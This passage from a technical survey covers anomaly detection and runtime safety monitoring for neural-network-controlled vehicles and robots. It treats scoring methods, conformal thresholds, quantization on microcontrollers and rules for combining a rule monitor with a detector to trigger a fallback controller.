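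If normal data follow a Gaussian distribution, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution, which *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses to choose the threshold. With two readings, one normal input in a thousand would exceed 13.8. However, real sensor data are rarely exactly Gaussian, and the mismatch is often largest among extreme values, where the threshold lies.

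### Adding memory with a fixed random network

The z-score and the Mahalanobis distance treat each moment separately, so they can miss a fault that only shows in the order of the readings. A *reservoir* adds a memory. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that its internal state carries over from one step to the next, and its connections are random and never trained. Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, use one with 64 state values. Each new input **f** changes the state **x** as follows:

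**x**(*t* + Δ*t*) = **x**(*t*) + (Δ*t*/τ) · (−**x**(*t*) + *g* **J** tanh(**x**(*t*)) + *h* **V** **f**(*t*))

Inside the brackets, −**x** makes old values fade, the fixed matrix **J** mixes the state values, and the fixed matrix **V** feeds in the new input. The constants *g* and *h* set the strength of the last two effects. In the 64-value version, Δ*t*/τ is 0.01, so old values fade by about 1% per step and an input leaves traces for roughly a hundred steps.

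The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the state from zero, **x**ᵀ**Λx**. Training runs normal data through the reservoir, adds up how its state values vary together, and inverts the resulting matrix to get **Λ**. Training took 2 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 35 minutes for the reference autoencoder.

To save time, Angioli and colleagues also replaced **J** with a circular shift, which passes each state value to its neighbour in a ring, and computed the score only once, at the end of a recording.

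A device could keep adjusting **Λ** while it runs. *Federated Learning with Reservoir State Analysis for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives an update whose computation time grows with the square of the number of state values, whereas that of a full inversion grows with the cube. Updating would let the detector adapt to gradual wear, but it could also adapt to a fault that develops slowly enough, and so miss it.

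### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from them. Engineers train it on normal data only, so it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the input **x** and its reconstruction **x̂**:

*s* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

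Reconstruction-based anomaly detection fails if the decoder is good enough to rebuild defects accurately. Bonazzi, Sutter and colleagues (2026) note in *TinyGLASS* that this may happen, particularly if a defect contains edges and textures that also occur in normal images.

Koutsoukos points out in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that some autoencoders blur fine details even in normal images, and that these details may not affect the controller's output. The paper proposes multiplying the error at each pixel by that pixel's influence on the controller. On the rover, errors in the texture of a carpet would then count for less than errors at the edge of a box.

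### Latent variables for camera images

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) describes an image with a set of *latent variables*. For each one, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training balances two aims: an accurate reconstruction, and latent variables that stay close to a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a latent variable is from that distribution:

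KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A variational autoencoder's anomaly score is the average KL divergence over several latent variables. For a latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence from a standard normal distribution is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. Only the encoder has to run during operation, which saves the decoder's memory and computing time.

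Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE*, trained a VAE with 30 latent variables on images from a driving simulator. They kept the five whose KL divergence varied most across scenes with different amounts of rain or brightness. One of the five was most sensitive to rain and another to brightness, so the detector could also indicate what had changed. On an unfamiliar road, the overall score rose but the rain and brightness scores stayed low, correctly indicating another cause. Selecting variables this way requires scenes with known rain and brightness levels, and the researchers struggled to find suitable ones in a dataset of real road images.

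### Choosing a threshold with split conformal calibration

*Split conformal calibration* sets the threshold without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. It works as follows:

1. Split the normal data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the scoring function on the training set, then leave it unchanged.
3. Score the *n* inputs in the calibration set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
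4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up".
5. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new score is higher.

*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses this rule to reject unreliable inputs to a generative model. Under this rule, the probability of an alarm on a new normal input is at most α.

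The calibration data and the new input must be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

For example, suppose the rover has 999 calibration scores and α is 1%. Then *k* = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th lowest score, which is also the tenth highest. A new score exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest of the 1,000 scores, including itself. For a normal input, this has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

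At 20 images per second, a 1% rate still means a false alarm every 5 seconds on average. With α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 999 scores and the average interval is 50 seconds. A lower rate needs more scores, because *k* would exceed 999. To limit false alarms to one per hour, the rover would need at least 71,999 calibration scores. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) also uses 0.1%, but its data arrive every 10 seconds, so false alarms occur about once every three hours.

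The bound holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the true rate with one particular set can be higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true rate as α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2), which for 999 scores and α = 1% is a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. For about 19 in 20 calibration sets of that size, the true rate would be between 0.5% and 1.7%. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), about 1,000 scores are enough for most purposes. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1% can use the fifth-highest score as the threshold instead of the tenth, but the detector will then miss more anomalies.

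Exchangeability is hard to achieve on a moving machine. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that data recorded over time usually violate it, because neighbouring readings resemble each other. If the rover's 999 images are consecutive, they cover only 50 seconds of one drive. Taking one image at a random moment from each of 999 drives would be much better. The bound then applies to a random image from a new drive under the same conditions, though false alarms will still come in bursts. The bound no longer applies under distribution shift. The scoring function must also stay fixed after calibration, so a reservoir that keeps adjusting **Λ** loses the guarantee.

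The bound also doesn't limit misses, since a detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy it. Researchers often measure how well a detector separates normal from anomalous inputs by its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it can make a detector look better than it is at a useful threshold. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) started from a camera detector with an AUC of 0.852. The detector caught 95.5% of anomalies but also raised false alarms on 25% of normal images, which would be five per second on the rover.

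### Accumulating evidence over several frames

A reflection may make a single image look unusual, while steam affects many images in a row. A detector can therefore reduce false alarms by combining evidence from successive frames. It first converts each score into a *p-value*. Hennhöfer and colleagues give the formula:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

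If nine of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, *p* is 10/1,000 = 0.01. For normal inputs, all p-values are about equally common. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) treats a departure from this pattern as direct evidence that exchangeability has failed, so engineers can check a calibration by looking for this departure in the p-values of fresh normal data.

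A *martingale* combines the frames' p-values into a running product. It starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by ε*p*^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√*p*, so a frame with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and one with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. For normal data the average factor is exactly 1, so *Ville's inequality* limits the probability that the product ever reaches λ to at most 1/λ. If the alarm threshold is λ = 100, the chance of a false alarm during the whole drive is at most 1%. Three frames in a row with *p* = 0.01 take the product from 1 to 125 and raise an alarm after 0.15 s. With *p* = 0.1, it takes 11 frames.

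However, the total rarely stays near 1. About three quarters of normal frames reduce it, and after a minute of normal driving it would typically be around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Steam that produces *p* = 0.01 in every frame would then have to last more than seven seconds to trigger the alarm. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software offers a version that restarts repeatedly and is therefore more sensitive to late changes.

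Ramakrishna and colleagues multiply only the factors from the last 20 frames, and they average the result over all values of ε because the best one depends on the anomaly. Koutsoukos gives another reason for using a short window. Camera images are correlated, so a martingale over the whole drive would grow even on normal data. With a sliding window, however, Ville's inequality no longer covers the whole drive, so the designer has to tune the threshold by experiment. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the inequality holds only if the sequence of p-values meets certain conditions, which it may not if the calibration set is single and fixed.

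The p-value formulas in Ramakrishna et al. and Koutsoukos omit the "+1". A single frame that scores higher than every calibration image then has *p* = 0, which makes the martingale infinite unless the program sets a lower limit on *p*.

A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) needs even less computation:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S* + *x* − ω)

The detector keeps a running sum with a minimum of zero. At each frame, it adds the score *x* and subtracts an allowance ω, and it raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose ω is 2, the threshold is 5 and normal scores are around 1. Starting from zero, a single score of 6 raises the sum to 4, and normal frames soon bring it back to zero. Three scores of 4 in a row raise it to 6 and trigger the alarm.

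Ramakrishna and colleagues apply a CUSUM to the logarithm of the martingale. On average, their detector raised the alarm 12.6 frames after conditions changed, which is almost a second at 13 frames per second. The extra arithmetic is negligible, but the delay leaves the vehicle less distance in which to stop.

### Quantization and recalibration

Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. *Quantization* replaces them with small integers, typically 8-bit ones, which take up a quarter of the memory and are faster to process on many chips. The standard conversion, which *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025) uses on an Arduino board, is

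real value = (*q* − zero point) × scale

where *q* is an integer from −128 to 127. To cover values from −1 to 3, the scale is 4/255 ≈ 0.0157 and the zero point is −64. The value 0.5 becomes *q* = −32, which converts back to 0.502. A value of 5 lies outside the range and becomes 3.

Clipping values to the 8-bit range could be a particular problem for anomaly detectors. Engineers choose the range from normal data, but an anomaly may produce values far outside it, and clipping would make them look more normal. If the final score is also a signed 8-bit number and the threshold is 127, no score can exceed the threshold. Computing the last few steps with more precision is therefore safer.

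Bansal and colleagues compared three ways to quantize a VAE for a small robot with a Jetson Nano computer. Each reduced the model's size by a factor of about 3.7.

- *Dynamic quantization* works out the ranges of intermediate values anew for each image. It took 90 ms per image.
- *Static quantization* fixes these ranges in advance using sample data, and took 56 ms.
- *Quantization-aware training* imitates the rounding during training, and took 57 ms.

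Dynamic quantization increased the VAE's training error the least, but quantization-aware training gave the highest AUC, even higher than the original network's. Training error is therefore a poor guide to how well a compressed detector works.

Quantization also makes the old threshold invalid, because the scores come from a slightly different function. Suppose the threshold is 4.1, with nine of the 999 calibration scores above it and another 30 between 3.9 and 4.1. If quantization raises every score by 0.2, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 4%. If it lowers them, the detector misses more anomalies. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore had to compute new calibration scores for their 8-bit VAE. Recalibrating requires no retraining; engineers run the calibration images through the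 finished program, ideally on the chip itself and with the same image resizing as in operation, and sort the scores again.

### A comparison on one microcontroller

Published timings are difficult to compare because they come from different chips. Angioli and colleagues therefore ran a reservoir and an autoencoder on the same NUCLEO-F401RE, a microcontroller board with an 84 MHz processor, 96 KB of working memory and 512 KB of storage. The task came from *MLPerf Tiny*, an industry benchmark for machine learning on small devices. The detector learns from sound recordings of toy cars that work normally and must then pick out faulty ones. The benchmark requires an AUC of 0.85 and uses the autoencoder as its reference detector.

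A new window of sound arrives every 32 ms. The benchmark's preprocessing measures the loudness of each window in 128 frequency bands and joins five successive windows into one input of 640 numbers. The autoencoder needs all five because it retains nothing between inputs. With a single window, the AUC of its floating-point version falls from 0.903 to 0.810. The reservoir retains information from earlier windows, so Angioli and colleagues also tested it with a single window and only 32 bands.

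| Detector | Numbers per input | Time | Share of 32 ms | Energy | Storage | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit autoencoder | 640 | 24.51 ms | 77% | 1,828 µJ | 270 KB | 0.860 |
| Reservoir, same input | 640 | 3.55 ms | 11% | 264 µJ | 176 KB | 0.897 |
| Reservoir, smaller input | 32 | 0.32 ms | 1% | 24 µJ | 24 KB | 0.869 |

The fastest reservoir is about 76 times as fast as the autoencoder. With identical inputs the reservoir is 6.9 times as fast, and the smaller input accounts for another factor of 11. The difference in accuracy, between 0.860 and 0.869, means little with only 248 test recordings. The low-computation statistical methods in the same study did not reach the target, and those that needed fewer operations than the reservoir had an AUC of at most 0.781.

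The timings leave out the preprocessing, which ran on another computer. The reservoir takes 0.32 ms, so converting sound into frequency bands could easily take longer than the detection. The times are medians of 21 runs, not worst-case execution times. Angioli and colleagues calculated the energy by multiplying the time by the power given in the chip's datasheet, so it is not an independent measurement.

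The 0.32 ms version calculates a score only at the end of a recording, after about six seconds, but a rover needs one every control period. Scoring at every step takes 0.72 ms, or 1.4% of the rover's 50 ms period. When the researchers averaged these scores over the recording, the AUC was 0.843, just below the target. They suggest that early scores are less reliable because the reservoir starts empty. That would matter less on a rover that runs continuously. However, a memory of a hundred steps would cover five seconds of driving, so a designer would probably have to shorten it.

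### Camera detectors

Images contain far more data than sound or motor currents, and most camera-based detectors have run on single-board computers or larger machines. Much of this work dates from 2021 to 2024.

| Detector | Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, all 30 latent variables (Ramakrishna and colleagues) | One core of a desktop processor | 400 ms |
| VAE, 5 latent variables (Ramakrishna and colleagues) | One core of a desktop processor | 74 ms |
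| Motion detector before optimization (Yuhas and colleagues) | Raspberry Pi 4 | 121 ms |
| 8-bit VAE, static quantization (Bansal and colleagues) | Jetson Nano | 56 ms |

In Ramakrishna and colleagues' experiment, using five of the 30 latent variables reduced the detector's running time from 400 to 74 ms, just within the simulated car's period of 77 ms. The encoder runs in either case, so the saving came from later processing and averaged 13 ms per omitted variable. The KL formula needs only a few operations, so much of the original 400 ms was probably due to inefficient software. The detector also used 2.49 GB of memory, too much for a microcontroller.

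Yuhas and colleagues reduced the computation by shrinking the images and using 8-bit arithmetic. For a VAE detector, this cut the response time by 37.5% and the AUC by 3.5%. For a detector of unusual motion between frames, it cut the response time by 51.2% and the AUC by 0.7%. On the Raspberry Pi, the motion detector's response time fell by as much as 83.5%, from 121 ms to about 20 ms.

Shrinking the input images can make a detector miss some kinds of anomaly. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, the VAE detector still recognised unusual brightness, with an AUC of 0.823, but its AUC for rain was 0.5, the same as guessing. The designer therefore has to test each kind of anomaly separately.

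An accelerator chip does not always help. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) moved part of a VAE to an accelerator connected by USB, and the data transfer increased the total time by 42%. Accelerators also support only certain operations. Yuhas and colleagues had to replace one that theirs lacked, and the encoder could then no longer output negative numbers. It was supposed to output the logarithm of each variance, which is often negative, so the latent variables became useless for detection. They solved the problem by having the encoder output the variance itself.

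More recently, Bonazzi and colleagues built TinyGLASS, a detector that runs entirely on the Sony IMX500, an image sensor with a built-in neural-network accelerator and 8 MB of memory. A compact image-recognition network extracts features from each patch of the image, and a small second network, trained on normal and artificially altered patches, scores each patch. The detector processes 20 images per second and uses 4.0 mJ for each, or 0.08 W. Its AUC on a standard set of industrial inspection images is 0.942, compared with 0.946 before quantization and 0.991 for the much larger network it is based on.

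A processing rate of twenty images per second matches the rover's 50 ms control period, but the score for each image may take longer than that to arrive. Inspection is also easier in one respect, because the camera sees the same type of object in every image, whereas a rover's view changes constantly even when nothing is wrong.

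## Rules for combining the two signals

The rule monitor outputs a verdict or a robustness value, and the anomaly detector outputs a score or an alarm. The designer has to decide how the two outputs together trigger takeover. Only some combinations preserve the guarantee that the rule monitor provides on its own.

| Pattern | Logic | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Takeover if the rule monitor or the detector raises an alarm | Survives |
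| Both | Takeover only if both raise an alarm | Lost, because the detector can veto the rule |
| Proposition | The detector's alarm appears in the specification as a true-or-false statement | Survives if an alarm can only make the specification harder to satisfy |
| Assumption check | The detector checks a condition that a safety proof takes for granted | The proof applies only while the condition holds |
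| Wider margin | A high score makes the rule monitor assume a worse state | Survives if the margin never falls below the proven one |
| Forecast | The monitor checks a learned prediction, minus an allowance for its error | Survives if the original rule stays active; the forecast adds a statistical bound |

### Why an extra alarm cannot break the guarantee

Let *R* be the recoverable set. At each check, the rule monitor lets the network keep control only if the rover is certain to obey its specification and stay in *R* until the next chance to take over, whatever the network commands. Now add a detector that can also trigger takeover. The rover is still safe, for the following reasons:

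1. While the network is in control, the rover is always in *R*. It starts there, and the rule monitor never permits a control period that might end outside.
2. Suppose the detector raises an alarm before the rule monitor does. Up to that moment the rover has moved exactly as it would have without a detector, so it is in *R*.
3. From every state in *R*, the fallback controller keeps the rover safe. This is the definition of *R*.

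If the rule monitor raises its alarm first, the detector has no effect. The proof doesn't depend on the detector's accuracy, so even a detector that raised alarms at random would preserve the guarantee, although its false alarms would limit how far the rover could travel.

The argument also covers returning control to the network. The rover stays in *R* while the fallback controller runs, because that controller keeps it safe from every state it passes through. The network can therefore resume whenever the rule monitor's check permits another period.

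The proof holds only if the fallback controller does not need the sensor that the detector has flagged. The rover's fallback applies the brakes and needs no camera. But if a drone uses its camera to find a landing spot, an alarm about the camera would start a manoeuvre that depends on it.

An unneeded stop must also be safe. The rover's specification covers only obstacles ahead, so stopping always satisfies it, even when a forklift is following closely behind and stopping is unsafe. To handle this case, the designer has to either add the forklift to the specification, which makes *R* smaller, or choose a different fallback.

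The detector must not delay the rule monitor. The quantized camera detector that Bansal and colleagues tested takes 56 ms per image. If the rover's program ran it before the rule monitor on the same processor core, each rule check would come more than one control period late.

Finally, the rule monitor must receive correct distances and speeds. In thick steam it may not receive them, and the rover may already be outside *R* when the detector raises the alarm. Braking is still sensible, but the rover is not guaranteed to stop in time.

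### Why a veto can break it

With "either", takeover happens at the earlier of the two alarms. With "both", it happens at the later one, or not at all if one alarm never comes.

In the well-lit corridor, the rule monitor raises an alarm when the rover is 1.0 m from the box and moving at 2 m/s, but the detector does not, because the images are ordinary. Three control periods later, the rover is 0.7 m from the box and has left the recoverable set. If the detector never raises an alarm, the rover hits the box. The guarantee now depends on the detector flagging every dangerous situation as unusual, which nobody can prove and which is false here.

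The "both" rule is still useful for milder responses. For example, a designer could require both alarms before the rover slows down at a distance of 3 m, as long as the braking rule can trigger takeover by itself.

### Miss and false-alarm rates

Let *m*₁ be the probability that the rule monitor misses a danger and *f*₁ the probability that it raises an alarm when there is no danger. Let *m*₂ and *f*₂ be the same probabilities for the detector.

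The "either" rule misses a danger only if both devices miss it, so its miss rate is at most the lower of the two devices' miss rates. It raises a false alarm if at least one device does, so its false-alarm rate is at most the sum of their false-alarm rates. For the "both" rule, the miss rate is at most the sum of the devices' miss rates, and the false-alarm rate is at most the lower of their false-alarm rates.

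| | Misses, if independent | Misses, in any case | False alarms, if independent | False alarms, in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | *m*₁*m*₂ | At most the smaller of *m*₁ and *m*₂ | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | From the larger of *f*₁ and *f*₂ up to *f*₁ + *f*₂ |
| Both | *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂ | From the larger of *m*₁ and *m*₂ up to *m*₁ + *m*₂ | *f*₁*f*₂ | At most the smaller of *f*₁ and *f*₂ |

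Suppose the rule monitor misses 5% of dangers and the detector misses 20%. A system that raises an alarm when either one fires misses 1% of dangers if the misses are independent, and at most 5% in any case. A system that requires both to fire misses 24% if the misses are independent, and between 20% and 25% in any case. A designer who has no evidence of independence should use the bounds.

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues provides data to check whether the rule and the detector miss errors independently. On clean images the network erred 20.2% of the time. The rule left 15.6 percentage points of error uncaught and the detector left 16.1. If their misses had been independent, counting an alarm from either one would have left 15.6 × 16.1 / 20.2 = 12.4 points uncaught. The measured figure was 12.7, so independence was a good approximation on these images, but these results don't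 show whether it would hold in fog. Requiring both alarms would have caught only just over 1 of the 20.2 points.

The drawback of the "either" rule is false alarms. At 20 frames a second, the rover's detector processes 72,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of normal frames cause a false alarm, the detector raises an average of 72 false alarms an hour. This average is the same whether or not false alarms on different frames are independent, but the number of separate stops is not, because several false alarms may fall within one stop.

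*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) presents GUARDIAN, a monitor for robots controlled by brain signals, and tests it on recordings from nine people who imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue. A neural network translates each recording into one of four commands, such as "grasp". GUARDIAN checks how uncertain the network is, how much electrical interference the signal contains, and how often the command flips. It also checks three logical rules, for example that the object is within reach. It halts the robot if any check fails.

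The four networks tested chose the right command only 27% to 46% of the time, and GUARDIAN halted the robot in 52% to 71% of trials. It decided correctly in 94% to 97% of trials, halting the robot when the command was wrong and letting it act when the command was right. The share of correct decisions is different from the miss rate. For the most accurate network, the published figures imply that the robot carried out a wrong command in nearly 4% of all trials. A separate noise test in the same paper gives only 36.5% correct decisions before any noise was added, so the result also depends on the set-up.

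Removing the logical rules lowered the share of correct decisions by about 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the network, and removing the uncertainty check lowered it by 7 to 12, so most of the benefit came from the uncertainty check. Each decision took less than a millisecond, but this was on server hardware.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

One way to reduce the effect of false alarms is to stop the rover only after three consecutive alarms. If frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the rover would make one unneeded stop about every 14,000 hours.

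Consecutive frames are not independent, because whatever made one frame look unusual is usually still there 50 ms later. Suppose that half of all false alarms are followed by another in the next frame. The 72 false alarms an hour then form about 36 separate episodes, a quarter of which last at least three frames, so the rover still makes nine unneeded stops an hour. In the worst case, the alarms come in groups of exactly three and cause 24 stops an hour.

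*Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) simulates this kind of persistence. In the strongest version of its model, the probability of a false positive is 10%, plus 8 percentage points for each positive among the detector's last five readings. Starting from five negative readings, the probability of three false positives in a row is 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.26, or 0.47%, compared with 0.1% if the readings were independent.

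Waiting for repeated alarms also increases misses, because one wrong reading interrupts the sequence. Ruchkin and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline using sonar. Its monitor should raise an alarm when the vehicle has lost the pipeline for ten consecutive readings, taken one per second. If the sonar software wrongly reports a pipeline in 10% of readings, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the monitor misses 65% of the cases in which the vehicle is lost. Reducing the error rate to 1% would reduce the misses to 9.6%.

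The detector can also output "unknown", and the designer has to decide how the combining rule treats it. In the pipeline monitor, an "unknown" can start the count, but a later "unknown" interrupts it, because the monitor raises an alarm only when the result is certain. If another 5% of readings were "unknown", the miss rate would rise from 65% to about 80%.

Ruchkin and colleagues wrote a program that helps engineers derive such formulas from a temporal-logic rule, though the user still has to choose which algebraic steps it may apply and in what order. The program needs labelled readings from the individual detectors but no examples of the whole monitor failing, which are rare and expensive to collect. Over 73 simulated missions, its estimates of the miss rate had a typical error of 0.015 for independent readings, compared with 0.013 for direct counting. With strongly persistent errors,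 it overestimated the miss rate by more than 0.1. Overestimating misses is safer than underestimating them, but assuming independent readings also underestimates the false alarms from a rule that requires consecutive alarms.

A less strict rule, such as requiring alarms in two of any three frames, is often a better compromise. Suppose the rover's detector misses 10% of dangerous frames and errors are independent. The probability that three given dangerous frames all cause an alarm is 73%, but the probability that at least two of them do is 97%. If errors are independent, the two-of-three rule would cause an unneeded stop about every seven hours. Persistent errors would increase this rate too, so the designer should measure it on recorded drives. Any rule that requires alarms in more than one frame also delays takeover by at least one frame.

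### Slowing down instead of stopping

A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. If the detector's alarm only limits the rover to 1 m/s, the braking distance falls from 0.5 m to 0.125 m, and the rover can keep driving. The guarantee still holds because the rule monitor stays active and its proof covers any command, including a command to slow down.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration on a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images, and the steering follows this estimate. Separate software commands "normal", "slow" or "halt", depending on the aircraft's position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. The designers wanted to avoid stopping the aircraft on the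 runway unnecessarily.

Three conventional monitors estimate the distance from the centre line independently of the network. One integrates GPS velocity, another finds the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third integrates acceleration. A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence, preferably GPS. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the selector and the software that issues the commands, with a proof that both are correct.

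Unlike under an "either" rule, a correct alarm from one monitor has no effect if the selected monitor is confident but wrong. In exchange for this risk, the system has a usable estimate more of the time and halts less often. The monitors also aren't fully independent. The image-processing monitor corrects the position in the GPS monitor, so a misread line can affect both.

The demonstration also includes a learned detector, which checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. It helps decide when the aircraft can recover from a temporary "slow" or "halt", but it doesn't trigger a stop. This is a sensible use of an unproven detector, provided the conventional monitors can still intervene afterwards.

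To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no miss or false-alarm rates, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can work but not how reliable it is.

### Putting the detector into the specification

The detector's alarm can also be a statement in a temporal-logic rule. If *u* means "the image is unusual", a designer could add this rule to the rover's specification:

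□ (*u* → ◇[0, 1 s] *v* < 0.5)

Whenever the image is unusual, the rover must slow to below 0.5 m/s within a second. The gap rule and the braking rule do not change, so an alarm can only add a requirement, and the guarantee still holds.

Under the specification "if the image is not unusual, the braking rule must hold", an alarm switches the braking rule off exactly when the rover is in danger. A false alarm would do the same on a clear day. A designer might write this specification because camera distances are unreliable in steam. To find such mistakes, the designer can check for each detector whether changing its output from "normal" to "unusual" could ever turn a violated specification into a satisfied one.

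NASA researchers have used this pattern for another aircraft that taxis using a camera and a neural network. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu use a tool called SYSAI to simulate many taxi runs and fit a statistical model of when the system fails. To save simulation time, SYSAI concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. Engineers then write SYSAI's results into rules for R2U2, the temporal-logic monitor.

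Dirt on the lens is one example. In SYSAI's analysis, dirt in most parts of the image does little harm, but dirt near the horizon or close to the front wheel can make the aircraft fail to follow the line. During operation, a conventional algorithm finds blocked areas, compares them with SYSAI's risk map and computes a weighted sum. If the sum exceeds a threshold, a statement in R2U2's formulas becomes true. The formulas then check that the blockage persists and has no other explanation, such as darkness. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would raise many more false alarms.

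This division of labour suits small hardware because the computationally heavy learning happens during development, and the aircraft needs only a map, a weighted sum and some logic. However, the risk map is still an empirical result from a simulator.

Thresholds that come from test results need similar care. In the simulations, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within the largest limit tested. Choosing the largest limit would avoid alarms, but the width of the runway determines what is safe.

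He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* extends the system to two neural networks. The first performs better overall but fails when dirt covers certain parts of the image. The second is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor finds dirt in a critical area, it switches to the second network, and it uses the fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. Another rule limits how often the system may switch back and forth. The rule monitor has to supervise the second network as well, because that network is also unproven and switching to it is not a takeover in the sense of the proof above.

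Statements can also come from a camera. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, a pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The designer supplies reference images of, say, a descending staircase. The statement "there is a staircase ahead" is true if the current embedding is within ε of a reference image's embedding. The rover's specification could then include "never a staircase ahead", which nobody could express using the measured distance and speed.

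Engineers can choose ε by conformal calibration, using recorded approaches to a staircase instead of normal data. For each approach, they note the largest distance among all frames that show the staircase. They then sort these values and set ε by the usual formula. On a new approach under the same conditions, the monitor has a probability of at least 1 − α of recognising the staircase in every frame that shows it. Calibrating an ordinary anomaly detector limits false alarms, whereas this method limits misses, but only for dangers recorded in advance.

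In a simulated driving task, this threshold raised the share of true events that the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. The events were arrivals at a goal, and a generous threshold is not necessarily safer for such statements. Recognising "the path is clear" too readily, for example, is dangerous. The experiments ran on two large graphics cards, so a rover would need a much smaller encoder and a new calibration for it.

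### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A safety proof for a vehicle rests on assumptions, for example that the brakes work as specified and that the distance estimate is accurate to within 0.1 m. A detector can check whether these still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, develop this idea for the underwater vehicle, whose controller they had verified in advance. The proof assumes that:

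- A1: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers
- A2: it moves as the model predicts
- A3: the error in the obstacle's distance is bounded
- A4: the errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are bounded
- A5: the vehicle overlooks no obstacles
- A6: it reports no obstacles that don't exist

Requiring all six at all times would cause needless alarms. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, A5 doesn't matter, and if it hasn't, A3 and A6 don't. The monitor should therefore check A1, A2, A4 and A5 when there is no detection, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 when there is one. (The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.)

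The vehicle can't measure the true distance to an obstacle, so each monitor can only estimate the probability that its assumption holds. Multiplying these probabilities would be wrong because the assumptions tend to fail together. Murky water, for example, can cause missed obstacles, false detections and meaningless distance readings at once. However the failures are related, the probability that at least one assumption fails is no greater than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If each of four assumptions has a 99% probability of holding, the probability that all four hold is at least 96%. Ruchkin and colleagues propose a tighter calculation that models the dependencies, but their paper is a plan and reports no test results.

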